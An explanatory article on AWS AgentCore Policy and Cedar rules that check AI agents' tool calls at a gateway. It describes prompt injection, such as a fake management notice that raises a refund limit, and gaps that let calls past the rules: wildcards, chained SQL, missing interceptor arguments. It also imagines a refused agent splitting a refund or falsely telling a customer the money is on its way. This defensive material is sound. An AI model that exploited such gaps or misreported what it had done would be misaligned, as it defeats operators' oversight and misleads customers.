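# Deterministic policy engines that check tool calls in cloud agent services

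## Why tool calls are checked outside the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and carries them out through tools, such as functions that look up an order, send an email or pay out money. Companies that run agents need to limit what those tools do, and cloud providers now sell policy engines for this purpose. A policy engine checks each action an agent proposes against stored rules and returns a decision to allow or deny it, without using the model. The fullest example is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers as part of its platform for building and running agents.

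A customer tells an online retailer's customer-service agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $60 back. The orchestrator, which is the software around the model, sends the model this message and a list of available tools. The model can only produce output, so it cannot issue the refund itself. Instead, it outputs a tool call, a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments. In this case, it requests the refund tool with the order number and an amount of 60. The orchestrator passes the call on, the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. Agents commonly list and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets one agent use a refund system from one supplier and a parcel tracker from another. In AgentCore, the calls go through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, where the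 policy engine checks them.

David Richardson, AWS's vice president for AgentCore, gave VentureBeat a typical rule for such an agent: it can refund up to $100 but must pass the customer to a human for anything higher. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post on AWS's security blog, lists other things a retailer would want to prevent, such as discounts on excluded products or access to one customer's data during another customer's session.

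### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose the $100 limit is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before every conversation. A good model will usually comply. But the limit is then just text that influences the model's output, and nothing checks the amount before the request reaches the refund system, so if the model mistakenly requests a larger refund, the system will pay it.

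A model can misapply a rule even when no one is attacking it. AWS's product documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, warns that agents may misinterpret business rules or act outside their intended authority. Suppose a customer has three broken items worth $80 each. A model might apply the retailer's $100 refund limit to each item and issue a single refund of $240. That is a defensible reading of a loosely worded instruction, but it isn't what the retailer meant.

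An attacker can make matters worse through prompt injection, which is text in a message, document or tool result that gets a model to follow instructions its user did not give. A customer might add a paragraph to the complaint, presented as a notice from management, that raises today's refund limit to $5,000. Or a third party might plant the same paragraph in a product review that the agent will later retrieve. AWS explains that this attack is possible because language models do not robustly separate commands from data, since both reach the model as tokens, the small units into which it divides text. A more firmly worded limit may well make the attack harder, but the limit is still text, and the model could still follow the attacker's text instead. Richardson told VentureBeat that this was the reason for putting the policy outside the agent.

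The security blog recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. As a design assumption, this means the limit should hold even when the model outputs the worst tool call it could, whether or not anyone believes the model is malicious. The assumption is workable because the model can act only through tool calls. These all pass through the orchestrator, where a policy engine can check them before they run.

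### Other places to put the limit

A retailer could write the check into the refund tool itself, so that the function refuses any amount above 100 regardless of what is said in the conversation. AWS concedes that hard-coded checks are more robust than prompts, but objects that security logic spread across many tools and services is difficult to audit and manage. This matters little for a company with one refund tool and one team. It matters more with every tool added, especially when another firm owns the tool's code. The location of the check also affects who can change a limit. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that security and compliance staff can define rules without modifying the agent's code.

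Another option is to take most of the choices away from the model. In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps and the model only fills in parts of it, for example by sorting complaints into categories. AWS's security post accepts this for well-understood processes but says that, used alone, it defeats the purpose of using a language model, since the result is a traditional application with a language-model interface. Some risk also remains, because if the workflow takes the refund amount from the model's reading of the complaint, the model still determines how much is refunded.

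*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses have a person review critical decisions before an agent acts. Agents are constantly delayed while they wait for these reviews, and the reviewers can develop what AWS calls approval fatigue. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, makes the same point in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, saying that people who approve actions one by one start to miss things over time. AWS says human approval will always have a role, and Richardson's own rule ends with a human, so a gate at $100 mainly changes which cases reach that person.

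Credentials can keep an agent out of an entire system. A retailer should give its agent no login for payroll, for example, whatever other controls it uses. But a credential that simply grants access to the refund tool allows a $6,000 refund as well as a $60 one, so something else has to check the arguments of the call. Credentials can also supply facts that the model can't invent. In one of AWS's examples, a discount depends on the customer's membership tier and the quantity ordered. A rule at the gateway can test both the tier, which comes from a user login token that the model can't alter, and the quantity, which comes from the model's tool call.

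AWS's case for a separate check outside both the agent and the tools follows from these comparisons. Nobody can trust the model's plan, so the model cannot also enforce the limits on it. Putting one checkpoint in front of all the tools also gives auditors a single set of rules to read, independent of the application's code. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at the company's 2026 conference that an agent should pick its plan, "but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

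This argument comes from a vendor, AWS, but it is sound within limits that AWS partly states itself. The check covers only traffic routed through the gateway. As AWS says, the approach also depends on the rules being easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, and a rulebook with hundreds of overlapping exceptions could lose that advantage. In practice, the gateway check can be used together with the alternatives. A careful retailer would put the refund limit in the prompt, so that the agent seldom proposes a refund it cannot make, enforce the limit at the gateway, and perhaps keep a cruder ceiling in the refund tool as well.

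### Small error rates over long tasks

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, made this case with numbers in his December 2026 keynote. He said that an agent that errs only 0.1% of the time has roughly a 35% chance of completing 1,000 loops correctly, according to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). In each loop, the agent chooses a step and carries it out. Garman added that nobody would trust an agent with high-stakes work on those odds.

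If each step independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that all n steps go right is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. That is closer to 37% than 35%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Longer tasks are less likely to finish without an error. At the same error rate, a 10-step task does so 99% of the time, and a 100-step task about 90% of the time. This is consistent with another remark from Garman's keynote, which Albertson quotes, that people who cannot trust agents will use them only for small tasks.

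Independence is a strong assumption, though. Real errors tend to cluster, because one misreading or successful injection can affect every later step. Suppose 99 runs in 100 contain no errors, and in the remaining run the agent has been misled and gets a tenth of its steps wrong. The average error rate is again 0.1% per step, yet 99% of runs are clean. So a per-step average does not by itself determine how many long tasks fail. Garman's calculation also counts every error as fatal, whereas an agent may notice a failed lookup and repeat it. The 37% figure illustrates how small error rates compound and is not a measurement of any agent.

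A gate stops only the errors that a rule describes, so it does not raise the 37% to 100%. If the retailer's rules cover half of the agent's mistakes, the rate of errors that get through falls to 0.05% per step, and the chance of a 1,000-step run without one rises to about 61%, still assuming that errors are independent. That is the chance of avoiding harm, not of finishing the job, because a refused call leaves a step incomplete. The rules do not catch the other half of the mistakes. For example, an $80 refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition is an error, but it satisfies the $100 rule.

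Greenlight is a new AWS service that drafts and checks such rules. Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, said in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) that it gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". The figure is plausible if it means that written rules are enforced on every call that reaches the gateway. It is not a success rate, but readers may mistake it for one if it is set beside Garman's 0.1%.

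### What "deterministic" means

Vendors call these checks deterministic, which means only that the same call, from the same identity, under the same rules and recorded state, always gets the same decision. Language models don't come with that guarantee. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, observes that asking an agent the same question twice can produce two answers and two different tool calls. Each tool call is a name with fields and values, so it is well suited to being checked by logical rules.

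For a policy engine to give identical requests the same decision, the request has to include more than the tool and its arguments. AWS writes that Cedar, its language for authorization rules, always produces the same decision for identical requests, whatever the order of evaluation or the state of the system. One of the rules in the same post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, so the engine needs the current time to apply it. A refund call that passes on day 89 will fail on day 91 with the same arguments. This is consistent with AWS's claim as long as the time counts as part of the request. Where a rule depends on earlier calls, the record of those calls counts as well.

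Because the engine's decisions are repeatable, an administrator can replay a disputed refund against the rules and see why the engine refused it, and a limit that held in a test will hold for the same request in production. But the engine also repeats any error in its rules. If someone sets the limit at $1,000 when the company meant $100, the engine will approve a $900 refund every time. According to Dickson, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent with itself, but not that it is the right rulebook. Some instructions can't be written as rules. In Bellamkonda's example, a finance department can set a refund cap, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

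The rules fix the response to each call in advance, but the agent remains as unpredictable as before. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) promotes Greenlight more broadly, as a way to control "rogue or unpredictable behavior by agents". Richardson told VentureBeat that the intention is to redirect the agent to reconsider. An agent whose $240 refund has just been refused might hand the customer to a human, as the retailer hopes, but it might also ask for three refunds of $80 or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

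### How AgentCore Policy developed

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (AWS, 2025) announced the preview of Policy on 2 December 2025. The preview intercepted every tool call and let teams write rules in plain language for conversion into Cedar. AWS made Policy generally available in thirteen of its regions on 3 March 2026. On 17 June it added guardrail conditions, which let a rule depend on a classifier's findings about content, such as a suspected prompt injection (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

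Until August 2026, the engine judged each request on its own. That month, AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) described those checks as "stateless by design" and introduced temporal policies, whose decisions depend on earlier events in the same session. Developers write these policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that supports all existing Cedar rules, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The latest addition is Greenlight, which AWS put into preview on 1 December 2026. It uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents and logs, and automated reasoning to look for conflicts among them. Once a team has approved the rules, Greenlight deploys them to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, according to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

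## How the gateway intercepts a tool call and decides it

To enforce a refund limit in AgentCore, an administrator stores it as a rule in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. The gateway appears to the agent as an MCP server with a list of tools. The functions and web services behind the gateway do the work. For each call, the gateway identifies the caller, turns the call into a request that the engine can evaluate, and forwards the call only if the engine allows it.

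The example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows only a user named John to use a refund tool, and only for refunds below $500. Suppose John works for the retailer, and the agent he is using proposes a $200 refund on order 12345.

### From tool call to authorization request

The agent sends the gateway its tool call along with proof of the caller's identity. According to Cedar's security documentation, the language only determines what an authenticated user may do, and the application around it has to authenticate the user first. In AgentCore, the gateway handles this authentication.

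Many gateways use OAuth, a common standard for delegated login. The caller then presents a JSON Web Token, which is a signed set of statements, or claims, about the user. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces how the gateway combines these claims with the tool call. For John's refund, the result would look like this:

| Part of the request | Where the gateway gets it | John's call |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The token's `sub` (subject) claim | `user-123` |
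| Tags on the principal | The token's claims | Username John, plus any role or scopes |
| Action | The name of the tool | `RefundTool___process_refund` |
| Resource | The gateway that received the call | The refund gateway |
| `context.input` | The arguments of the call | Order 12345, amount 200 |

A gateway can instead use IAM, AWS's system for identities and permissions. The principal is then the caller's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), an identifier that includes an account number and usually a role. AWS's *Schema constraints* notes that these principals have no tags, so a rule has to match on the ARN, for example by accepting any caller from one account.

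The request omits the conversation, including the customer's complaint, the system prompt and the model's reasoning, except for any text the model copies into an argument. A prompt injection can therefore change which tool the model calls and with what arguments, but not whose token comes with the call.

The principal can represent a person or an agent, depending on how the company issues tokens. In AWS's overview, the username is "refund-agent". If an agent uses its own token for every user's requests, the policy engine can't distinguish John's requests from a colleague's, so it can't apply a rule about John.

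The customer's own code can also change a request before the engine evaluates it. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (HKU SPACE AI Hub, 2026) describes a design in which the gateway first passes each request to a function called an interceptor. The function reads the caller's token, checks whether the caller's organisation may use the tool, and generates a new token with claims limited to that organisation, after which the policy engine evaluates the call. A bug in the interceptor could make the engine apply its rules to the wrong person, even if the engine itself works correctly.

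### The decision rule

Every Cedar rule is either a permit or a forbid. Its scope names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it may add conditions in `when` and `unless` clauses. Without its prefixes and full identifiers, the rule for John looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == "RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == "refund-gateway"
)
when { username == "John" && amount < 500 };
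```

As Cedar's guide defines it, a rule matches a request when the request fits the scope, every `when` condition is true and every `unless` condition is false. The engine evaluates all the rules that apply to a request and then combines the results. It allows the call if and only if at least one permit matches and no forbid matches. If P is the set of matching permits and F is the set of matching forbids, then:

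allow ⇔ P ≠ ∅ and F = ∅

Only the contents of the two sets matter, so the order of the rules makes no difference. Many firewalls, by contrast, apply the first rule that matches, so moving a line can change the outcome. The formula also lets anyone editing a Cedar rulebook add a permit without causing a refusal, or add a forbid without letting a new call through.

John's $200 refund matches the permit, and there are no forbids, so the engine allows it. If he asks for $900, the amount doesn't match the permit, so the engine denies the call. If his colleague Maria asks for $200, the engine denies the call because the username doesn't match. No rule mentions Maria or $900 refunds, but the engine denies both calls because no rule permits them, which is what default deny means. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out that an engine with no rules denies everything for the same reason.

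AWS's example has a small mistake. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the condition is `amount < 500`, so John can't refund exactly $500. The condition should use `<=`.

Suppose the retailer discovers that the refund tool sometimes pays customers twice. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a forbid for this situation, which unconditionally blocks every principal from using the refund action on the refund gateway. Once the retailer adds it, John's $200 call matches both the permit and the forbid, and the engine denies it no matter how many permits the call matches. After the retailer repairs the tool and deletes the forbid, the original permit works again. The same page has a forbid that blocks one suspended user from every tool.

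Exceptions to a forbid rule go in its `unless` clause, which is easy to misread as granting permission. AWS states that the clause only defines when the forbid does not apply. A rule that forbids refunds unless the user is John blocks everyone else, but John still needs a permit rule to issue refunds.

### How the tools become a schema

A rule won't work if it misspells `amount` or compares a number with text. To catch such errors, AgentCore generates a schema from the gateway's tool manifest, the machine-readable list of tools and their arguments. The schema lists the principals, actions and fields that rules may refer to, with their types.

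The manifest entry in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* describes a tool called `process_refund` with one required argument, a whole number called `amount`. AgentCore turns each tool into an action, named by joining the names of the target (the service behind the gateway) and the tool with three underscores. The `amount` argument becomes a field of `context.input` with the type Long, Cedar's integer type. Text becomes String, true-or-false values become Bool, and JSON's general number type becomes Decimal.

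An open-source schema generator from Cedar (2025) keeps a tool's optional arguments optional in the schema it produces. For one sample tool, which reserves time for a task, the schema lists the hours as a required integer and the priority as an optional one. A rule that reads the priority without first checking that the call includes one will fail Cedar's validation.

AgentCore validates a new rule against the gateway before accepting it, so the administrator who creates the rule needs permission to call the gateway, according to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*. Validation should catch a misspelled action name. AWS's refund example and overview write the action name with two underscores, while the tutorial and several other AWS pages use three. If the gateway has generated the name with three underscores, the name with two doesn't match any action.

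The schema covers the form of the arguments but not their meaning. A Long could be a number of dollars or cents. If the refund tool expects cents, John's limit is $5, and the rule still passes validation. AWS also runs logical proofs about what a set of rules permits (covered in a later section), but someone who knows the tool has to choose the unit.

### Which tools the agent can see

An agent normally requests a list of tools from the gateway before calling one. The gateway leaves out any tool that the caller could never use. At this point it has the caller's identity but not the arguments, since there is no call yet.

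According to AWS's security blog, the gateway handles this with partial evaluation, a Cedar feature that fills in the known values and simplifies what remains. For John, the username test is true, so the rule reduces to `amount < 500`. Some amounts satisfy that condition, so the refund tool appears in his list. For Maria, the username test is false and no other permit covers her, so the gateway omits the tool. With the forbid on the refund tool in place, John wouldn't see it either.

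Filtering probably prevents many pointless attempts to call tools, and it keeps descriptions of unusable tools out of the prompt. AWS argues that it also removes an entire class of risk, because a model can't try to call a tool if it has no information about it. But the tool's name may still be in a list that the agent fetched before an administrator changed the rules, or in text that an attacker planted, and the model can then put that name in a tool call.

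The list also can't show limits on arguments. The refund tool is in John's list even though the engine will deny his $900 refund. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* says that a tool is listed if the caller could use it in at least some circumstances, and that being listed does not guarantee that a later call will succeed. The engine therefore evaluates every tool call separately, with its full arguments.

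### What the agent receives

When the engine allows a call, the gateway forwards it to the tool and returns the tool's result, with the field `isError` set to false. When the engine denies a call, the tool never runs. The gateway returns a result in the same format, but with `isError` set to true and an explanation in place of the tool's output. The explanation begins with `AuthorizeActionException` and includes the phrase "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement". If no permit matched, it also includes a note in brackets that the gateway denied the call by default.

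The orchestrator therefore receives a refusal as a tool result that contains an error, and can pass the text to the model like any other result. The documented message for a default denial gives neither the rule nor the limit. An agent that requests a $900 refund for John is told that the call failed, but not whether the amount or the user was the problem, or that $499 would have worked. This hides the rules from an attacker who is probing them, but it also leaves an honest agent to guess. A retailer that wants large refunds to go to a human still has to put that instruction in the prompt.

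### Log-only and enforce modes

Because of default deny, attaching an incomplete set of rules to a busy gateway could immediately block legitimate tool calls. AWS therefore offers a log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but the gateway doesn't enforce them. An administrator can apply this mode to a whole engine or to a single rule.

The setting for a whole engine is part of its connection with a gateway and can be `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (Kanno, 2025) describes a test of `LOG_ONLY` in December 2025, during the preview, with a $1,000 limit on refunds. Kanno, an engineer at the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, requested refunds of $500 and $2,000, and the tool processed both. The trace, a step-by-step record of how the gateway handled a request, showed a decision of `DENY` for the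 $2,000 refund. Log-only mode is therefore not a sandbox, and a tool connected to a real payment system would pay out a refund even if the decision was `DENY`.

A single rule can also be in log-only mode while the engine enforces the rest. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* calls a rule's normal state `ACTIVE`. The engine evaluates both kinds on each request, but only active rules determine the decision. The engine's setting overrides the rule's, so an active forbid rule can't stop a call when the whole engine is in log-only mode.

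For each log-only rule, AWS counts the requests the rule matched and the requests whose decision it would have changed. The second count, `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, is more useful because a forbid rule might match a thousand calls a day but change no decisions if the active rules already deny all those calls. AWS treats a flip count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. An administrator should also check a separate metric for incomplete evaluations before relying on the zero.

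The engine tests each log-only rule against the active rules but not against other log-only rules, which can mislead a team trying out several at once. Suppose the retailer drafts a permit for a new discount tool and a forbid that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. While both are log-only, the permit's count includes limited-edition discounts that the forbid would block. The forbid's count is zero because, with no active permit, the engine already denies every discount. The forbid's count becomes informative once the team activates the permit, but by then the agent can already discount limited editions.

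An administrator needs the trace to see why the engine allowed or denied a call. Kanno's trace of the $2,000 refund recorded the engine's mode, the decision, the reason and the rules that determined the outcome. The list of rules was empty because no rule permitted the refund. The gateway's ordinary logs were less helpful because, in log-only mode, the entries for the two refunds looked alike. According to AWS's product overview, its monitoring service, CloudWatch, captures every enforcement decision in metrics and logs, but AWS's current instructions for log-only rules direct administrators to traces and metrics. Administrators have to turn on tracing for the gateway first.

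### Denials and evaluation errors

A call can also fail because the gateway couldn't get a decision. The gateway acts under its own IAM role, which needs permission to request a decision on a call, to request the list of tools a caller may see, and to read the engine's configuration. AWS warns that if these permissions are missing, the gateway reports an `InternalServerException` and refuses every tool call, even those the permits allow.

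Jinno, also of Classmethod, ran into this problem in December 2025 after attaching an engine to an existing gateway. *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine to an existing gateway* (Jinno, 2025) describes how the request for a list of tools failed. Jinno suspected the rules and deleted all of them, both on this gateway and on a second one that worked. The second gateway then returned an empty list, which is correct when nothing is permitted, but the first still returned the error. Its role had permission only to read the gateway's own details, and adding the missing permissions fixed it.

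The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. In Jinno's test, both gateways returned HTTP status 200, the code for success, and the error appeared only in the body of the response. The trace of the failed request contained a 403, the code for a forbidden request, but AWS's *Errors* assigns 403 both to a request that the policy engine denied and to a caller without permission for an operation. An administrator therefore has to read the name of the error. `AuthorizeActionException` means that the engine reached a decision and the rules may need attention. In a case like Jinno's, `InternalServerException` means that the role needs attention.

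In enforce mode, the missing permissions block every call, which is at least safe. In log-only mode, the fault can go unnoticed. According to AWS, if the role can't read the engine's configuration, evaluation fails silently and the problem surfaces only when someone switches to enforcement. So if a trial records no denials, the rules may be fine or the engine may never have run. An operator can find out by sending a call that the rules should deny and checking the trace for `DENY`.

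If a single rule causes an error, Cedar skips it, and the source code specifies that the decision is then the same as if the rule did not exist. Skipping a permit can at worst cause a refusal. Skipping a forbid is more dangerous, because a call that the forbid should have stopped will go through if some permit matches it. The main protection is validating the rules against the schema. Cedar's documentation says that rules that pass validation don't cause runtime errors, as long as the requests also conform to the schema.

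## What a rule about a single call can and cannot say

A Cedar rule can read facts from the request, compare them, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". It cannot run a loop, contact another service, remember a value or change the request. Cedar's designers deliberately left these abilities out, and these limits determine which of a retailer's policies an administrator can write as rules.

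### What Cedar gives up

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists four goals for an authorization language. The language should be expressive enough for real applications, decide requests quickly, guard against mistakes in the rules, and let analysis tools determine precisely what the rules permit. Expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals. A retailer could write any refund policy in Python, but the program might never finish, or might alter a customer's record while deciding. It would also be hard to prove what the program permits in every case.

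Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation ends. Most operations take constant time, and those that work through a set take time proportional to its size. Rules have no side effects, so evaluating one can't affect another. These restrictions also let analysis tools translate rules into logical formulas and prove facts about them, which a later section covers. The validator uses types to reject mismatches, and can also use them to warn about some conditions that are always true or always false.

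The lack of loops matters most when a tool takes a list. Cedar can test whether a set contains one value, or any or all of several values, but it can't examine the elements one by one. Suppose the retailer adds a batch tool that accepts a list of refunds, each with its own amount. An administrator would have no practical way to require that every amount be below $500, or that the amounts add up to less than $2,000.

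Cedar rules can also express less in AgentCore than they can elsewhere. In Cutler and colleagues' example of a to-do-list application, one rule lets users do anything to a list they own, because the application gives the engine data about each list and its owner. In AgentCore the resource is always a gateway, and AWS does not let administrators define new entity types. An order therefore appears only as a number among the arguments, and a rule cannot look up who owns it.

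### The kinds of rule

Most of these examples come from AWS's catalogue of common patterns, shortened here by leaving out prefixes and full identifiers.

| What the rule tests | Core of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | `forbid` when `username == "suspended-user"` | Blocks one user from every tool |
| Role | `permit` when `role == "admin"` | Lets administrators use a deletion tool |
| Tool | `forbid` when `action == "RefundTool___process_refund"` | Turns off refunds for everyone |
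| Argument value | `permit` when `paymentMethod == "credit-card"` | Accepts card payments only |
| Presence of an argument | `permit` when `context.input has shippingAddress` | Accepts an order only if it has an address |
| Set membership | `permit` when `["US", "CA", "MX"].contains(country)` | Calculates shipping rates for three countries |
| Time of day | `permit` when the time is from `9h` to `17h` | Allows refunds during working hours |
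| Nothing | `forbid (principal, action, resource)` | Stops every tool call |

One rule can combine several of these tests. The refund rule for John, for example, tests the user, the tool and the amount.

The last rule in the table is an emergency stop. It names no gateway, so it should apply to every gateway that shares the engine. The opposite is a permit that lets everyone use every tool on one gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub describes an insurance company's agent whose rules start with such a permit and add forbids for particular cases, such as one that stops policyholders from getting summaries of all claims. This approach saves work but loses much of the protection of default deny, because any tool added to the gateway later is open to every authenticated user until an administrator writes a forbid for it.

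Role rules often depend on matching text. In *Everything is Under Control*, mgbec describes building a gateway with separate permissions for engineering and marketing staff. mgbec found that AgentCore has no entity type for groups, although an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* refers to a `Group`. mgbec got the rule working by searching the user's list of groups with the wildcard pattern `*engineering*`, which also matches a group called "non-engineering". Such a mistake may be harder to notice in a permit than in a forbid, because people who are wrongly let in may not complain, while people who are wrongly blocked probably will.

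Callers who sign in through IAM have no tags, so a rule can't test their department or membership tier at all.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether plain Cedar rules can use the current time. The page on schema constraints lists the tool's arguments, `context.input`, as the only available context. The newer AWS authoring guide, which also covers Dogwood, states that these rules can read `context.system.now`, and it is the better source for current behavior.

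That clock runs on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and AWS's Chinese-language page on time rules, *Time-based 政策支持*, warns that the engine does not convert time zones. Nine to five in New York is 14:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter but 13:00 to 21:00 in summer. A retailer there would have to edit its working-hours rule twice a year or accept an hour's error. AWS's example rule tests only the time of day, so it also allows refunds on Sundays.

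### Facts from the token and facts from the model

AWS distinguishes between identity claims, which come from a signed token, and a tool call's arguments, which the model writes. AWS justifies the engine by saying that rules limit the arguments to allowed values, so the engine rejects any other value regardless of what the model does.

Such a rule blocks values outside its limits, but a wrong value can fall within them. Suppose a customer returns a $40 toaster, and John's agent confuses two orders and requests a $400 refund on the wrong one. The amount is below $500 and the user is John, so the engine allows the call. The engine can't catch the mistake because the request doesn't show what the customer paid or which order the complaint was about.

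The cap on refunds still limits the damage, because the refund tool pays out the amount in the call. An agent can't obtain $900 by writing 400. Other arguments only describe the situation, and a rule that relies on them offers much weaker protection. AWS's rule for bulk discounts requires a Platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items, and it excludes limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the token, but the model supplies the list of product types. If it leaves `limited_edition` off the list, the engine allows the discount.

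The rule against refunds more than 90 days after purchase has the same weakness. It compares the current time with the order date in the call's arguments, so an agent that gives last week's date for a year-old order can get a refund the rule should block, unless the refund tool looks up the date itself. The date's type may also be a problem, because AWS's list of argument types doesn't include dates. An administrator should check how the generated schema treats the order date before copying this rule.

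An administrator can often strengthen a rule by comparing an argument in the call with a claim in the token. Cedar can compare any two values in a request if their types match. A rule could therefore let an agent open a customer's record only if the customer number in the call equals the one in the token. If a prompt injection misled the agent into requesting another customer's record, the engine would deny the call. The token must identify the customer, so a single token that the agent uses for everyone would not work.

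Temporal policies can partly make up for facts that no token contains. For instance, they can allow a transfer only to an account number that a lookup tool returned earlier in the session.

### Limits on numbers, text and size

AWS's *Limitations* and AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* set out further restrictions. AWS does not raise any of these size quotas on request.

| Subject | Limit |
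|---|---|
| Fractions | No floating-point numbers; decimals have at most four places |
| Text patterns | The `*` wildcard, but no regular expressions |
| Size of one rule | 10 KB |
| All the rules for one resource in an engine | 200 KB |
| Rules in one engine | 1,000 |
| Schema for one engine | 400 KB |
| Engines per account in each region | 1,000 |

Four decimal places are enough for prices in dollars and cents, though not for some exchange rates. The limit on text patterns is more serious. Cedar's wildcard matches any text of any length, so it can't specify that an order number has exactly six digits, as regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, can. A retailer might use the pattern `*@example.com` to make sure its agent emails only colleagues. But if the email tool accepts several addresses in one argument, an outside address followed by a colleague's also matches.

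A gateway can reach the 200 KB limit long before it has 1,000 rules. John's rule is about 320 characters in full, mostly because of the long identifiers, so 200 KB holds roughly 600 rules of that length. A company with more employees than that would not have space for one such rule each. Rules based on roles avoid this problem because one rule can cover a whole department.

The schema limit applies to the combined tools of all gateways that share an engine. How much of the limit they use depends on the number of tools and the complexity of their arguments. If each tool took up 1 KB, an engine could cover 400 tools, but a single gateway's default quotas allow 100 targets with 1,000 tools each. AWS advises companies that exceed the limit to use separate engines for different gateways or remove tools they no longer need.

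A rule about a particular tool also has to name the exact gateway. When mgbec's deployment software deleted and recreated the gateway, the new one had a different identifier, so none of the old rules matched it and the engine refused every call by default. Recreating the gateway would be more dangerous if there were a general permit that named no gateway, because that permit would still match while the forbids for the old gateway would not.

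### Why the design of the tool matters

A rule can test only what appears as a separate argument. The refund tool takes an amount as an argument, so an administrator can cap the amount. A tool that takes a database query or a shell command as free text puts the whole action in one argument, so a Cedar rule can check little of what the action does.

According to mgbec, Cedar can't allow SELECT queries, which read data, while refusing DELETE queries, and in practice this is right. A rule can read the query like any other argument and require it to match `SELECT*`, but this would refuse a harmless query that starts with WITH. It would also accept `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders`, which deletes every order if the database runs both statements. A rule that forbids `*DELETE*` would miss DROP, which removes a whole table, and would block a harmless query that mentions a column called DELETED_AT. Shell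 commands are even harder to check, because a command can run a script whose contents are not in the call.

One remedy is to split a broad tool into narrow ones. On mgbec's gateway, `run_query` and `delete_records` are separate tools, and a forbid rule keeps engineers from using `delete_records`. But `run_query` still accepts any SQL, so if its database account can delete data, an engineer's agent could get around the rule by sending a DELETE statement. That account should therefore have read-only access.

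The insurance agent has a similar tool, `text_to_sql`. Rules at the gateway determine who can use it. AWS Lake Formation, a service that manages access to stored data, limits each user to certain rows and columns, even if the agent writes a query for all the data.

Narrowing a tool can also limit what rules can check. If the retailer replaced its refund tool with one that takes only an order number and looks up what the customer paid, the agent could no longer refund $400 on a $40 toaster. But the call would no longer include an amount, so a rule couldn't cap it, and the $500 limit would have to move into the tool. A tool that accepts both an order number and an amount, and checks the amount against the order, keeps both protections.

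### Interceptors

When a rule needs a fact that is in neither the token nor the arguments, the customer can supply it with an interceptor, which is code that AWS Lambda runs on demand. AWS's *Types of interceptors* explains that a request interceptor can change a call before it reaches the tool, or return a response that the gateway passes to the agent without calling the tool. A response interceptor can change the result of a call before the agent receives it.

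The gateway that mgbec built uses both. Its request interceptor stores call counts in a database and limits marketing staff to 20 calls an hour, engineers to 50 and administrators to 100. Its response interceptor removes card numbers, phone numbers and other personal details from results, depending on the user's group. The gateway's logs and traces still contain those details, because AgentCore records the tool's output before the interceptor edits it.

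According to mgbec, the request interceptor runs after the Cedar rules. HKU SPACE AI Hub says the interceptor runs first, and its design for the insurance agent depends on this. The design is meant to keep users in the European Union from opening individual claims. A user's location is in a database that Cedar can't query, so the interceptor looks it up and adds it to the call as an argument called `geography`. A Cedar rule then forbids the two tools that open individual claims if `geography` is "EU".

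The published code lets users open claims if they are missing from the location table. The interceptor sets `geography` to "UNKNOWN" for these users, and no forbid covers that value, so the general permit applies. The forbids also fail to match if the argument is absent, as it would be if the interceptor were not running. This can easily happen because AgentCore's operation for updating a gateway replaces the entire configuration, and mgbec lost interceptors several times by leaving them out of an update.

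A safer design would permit these two tools only when `geography` is "US", so a missing or unknown location would lead to a refusal. But `geography` is passed alongside the arguments the model writes, so the model can fill in "US" itself if the interceptor is not there to overwrite it.

Interceptors also make the system harder to analyse. AWS rejected general-purpose languages for writing rules because programs in them can have side effects or fail to finish, and an interceptor is such a program. Analysis of the Cedar rules can prove that the engine refuses every request marked "EU" for the two tools that open individual claims, but not that the interceptor marks the right requests, which depends on the customer's code and the table it reads. Interceptors are slower to change, too, because the customer has to redeploy the function, whereas a new forbid rule takes effect immediately.

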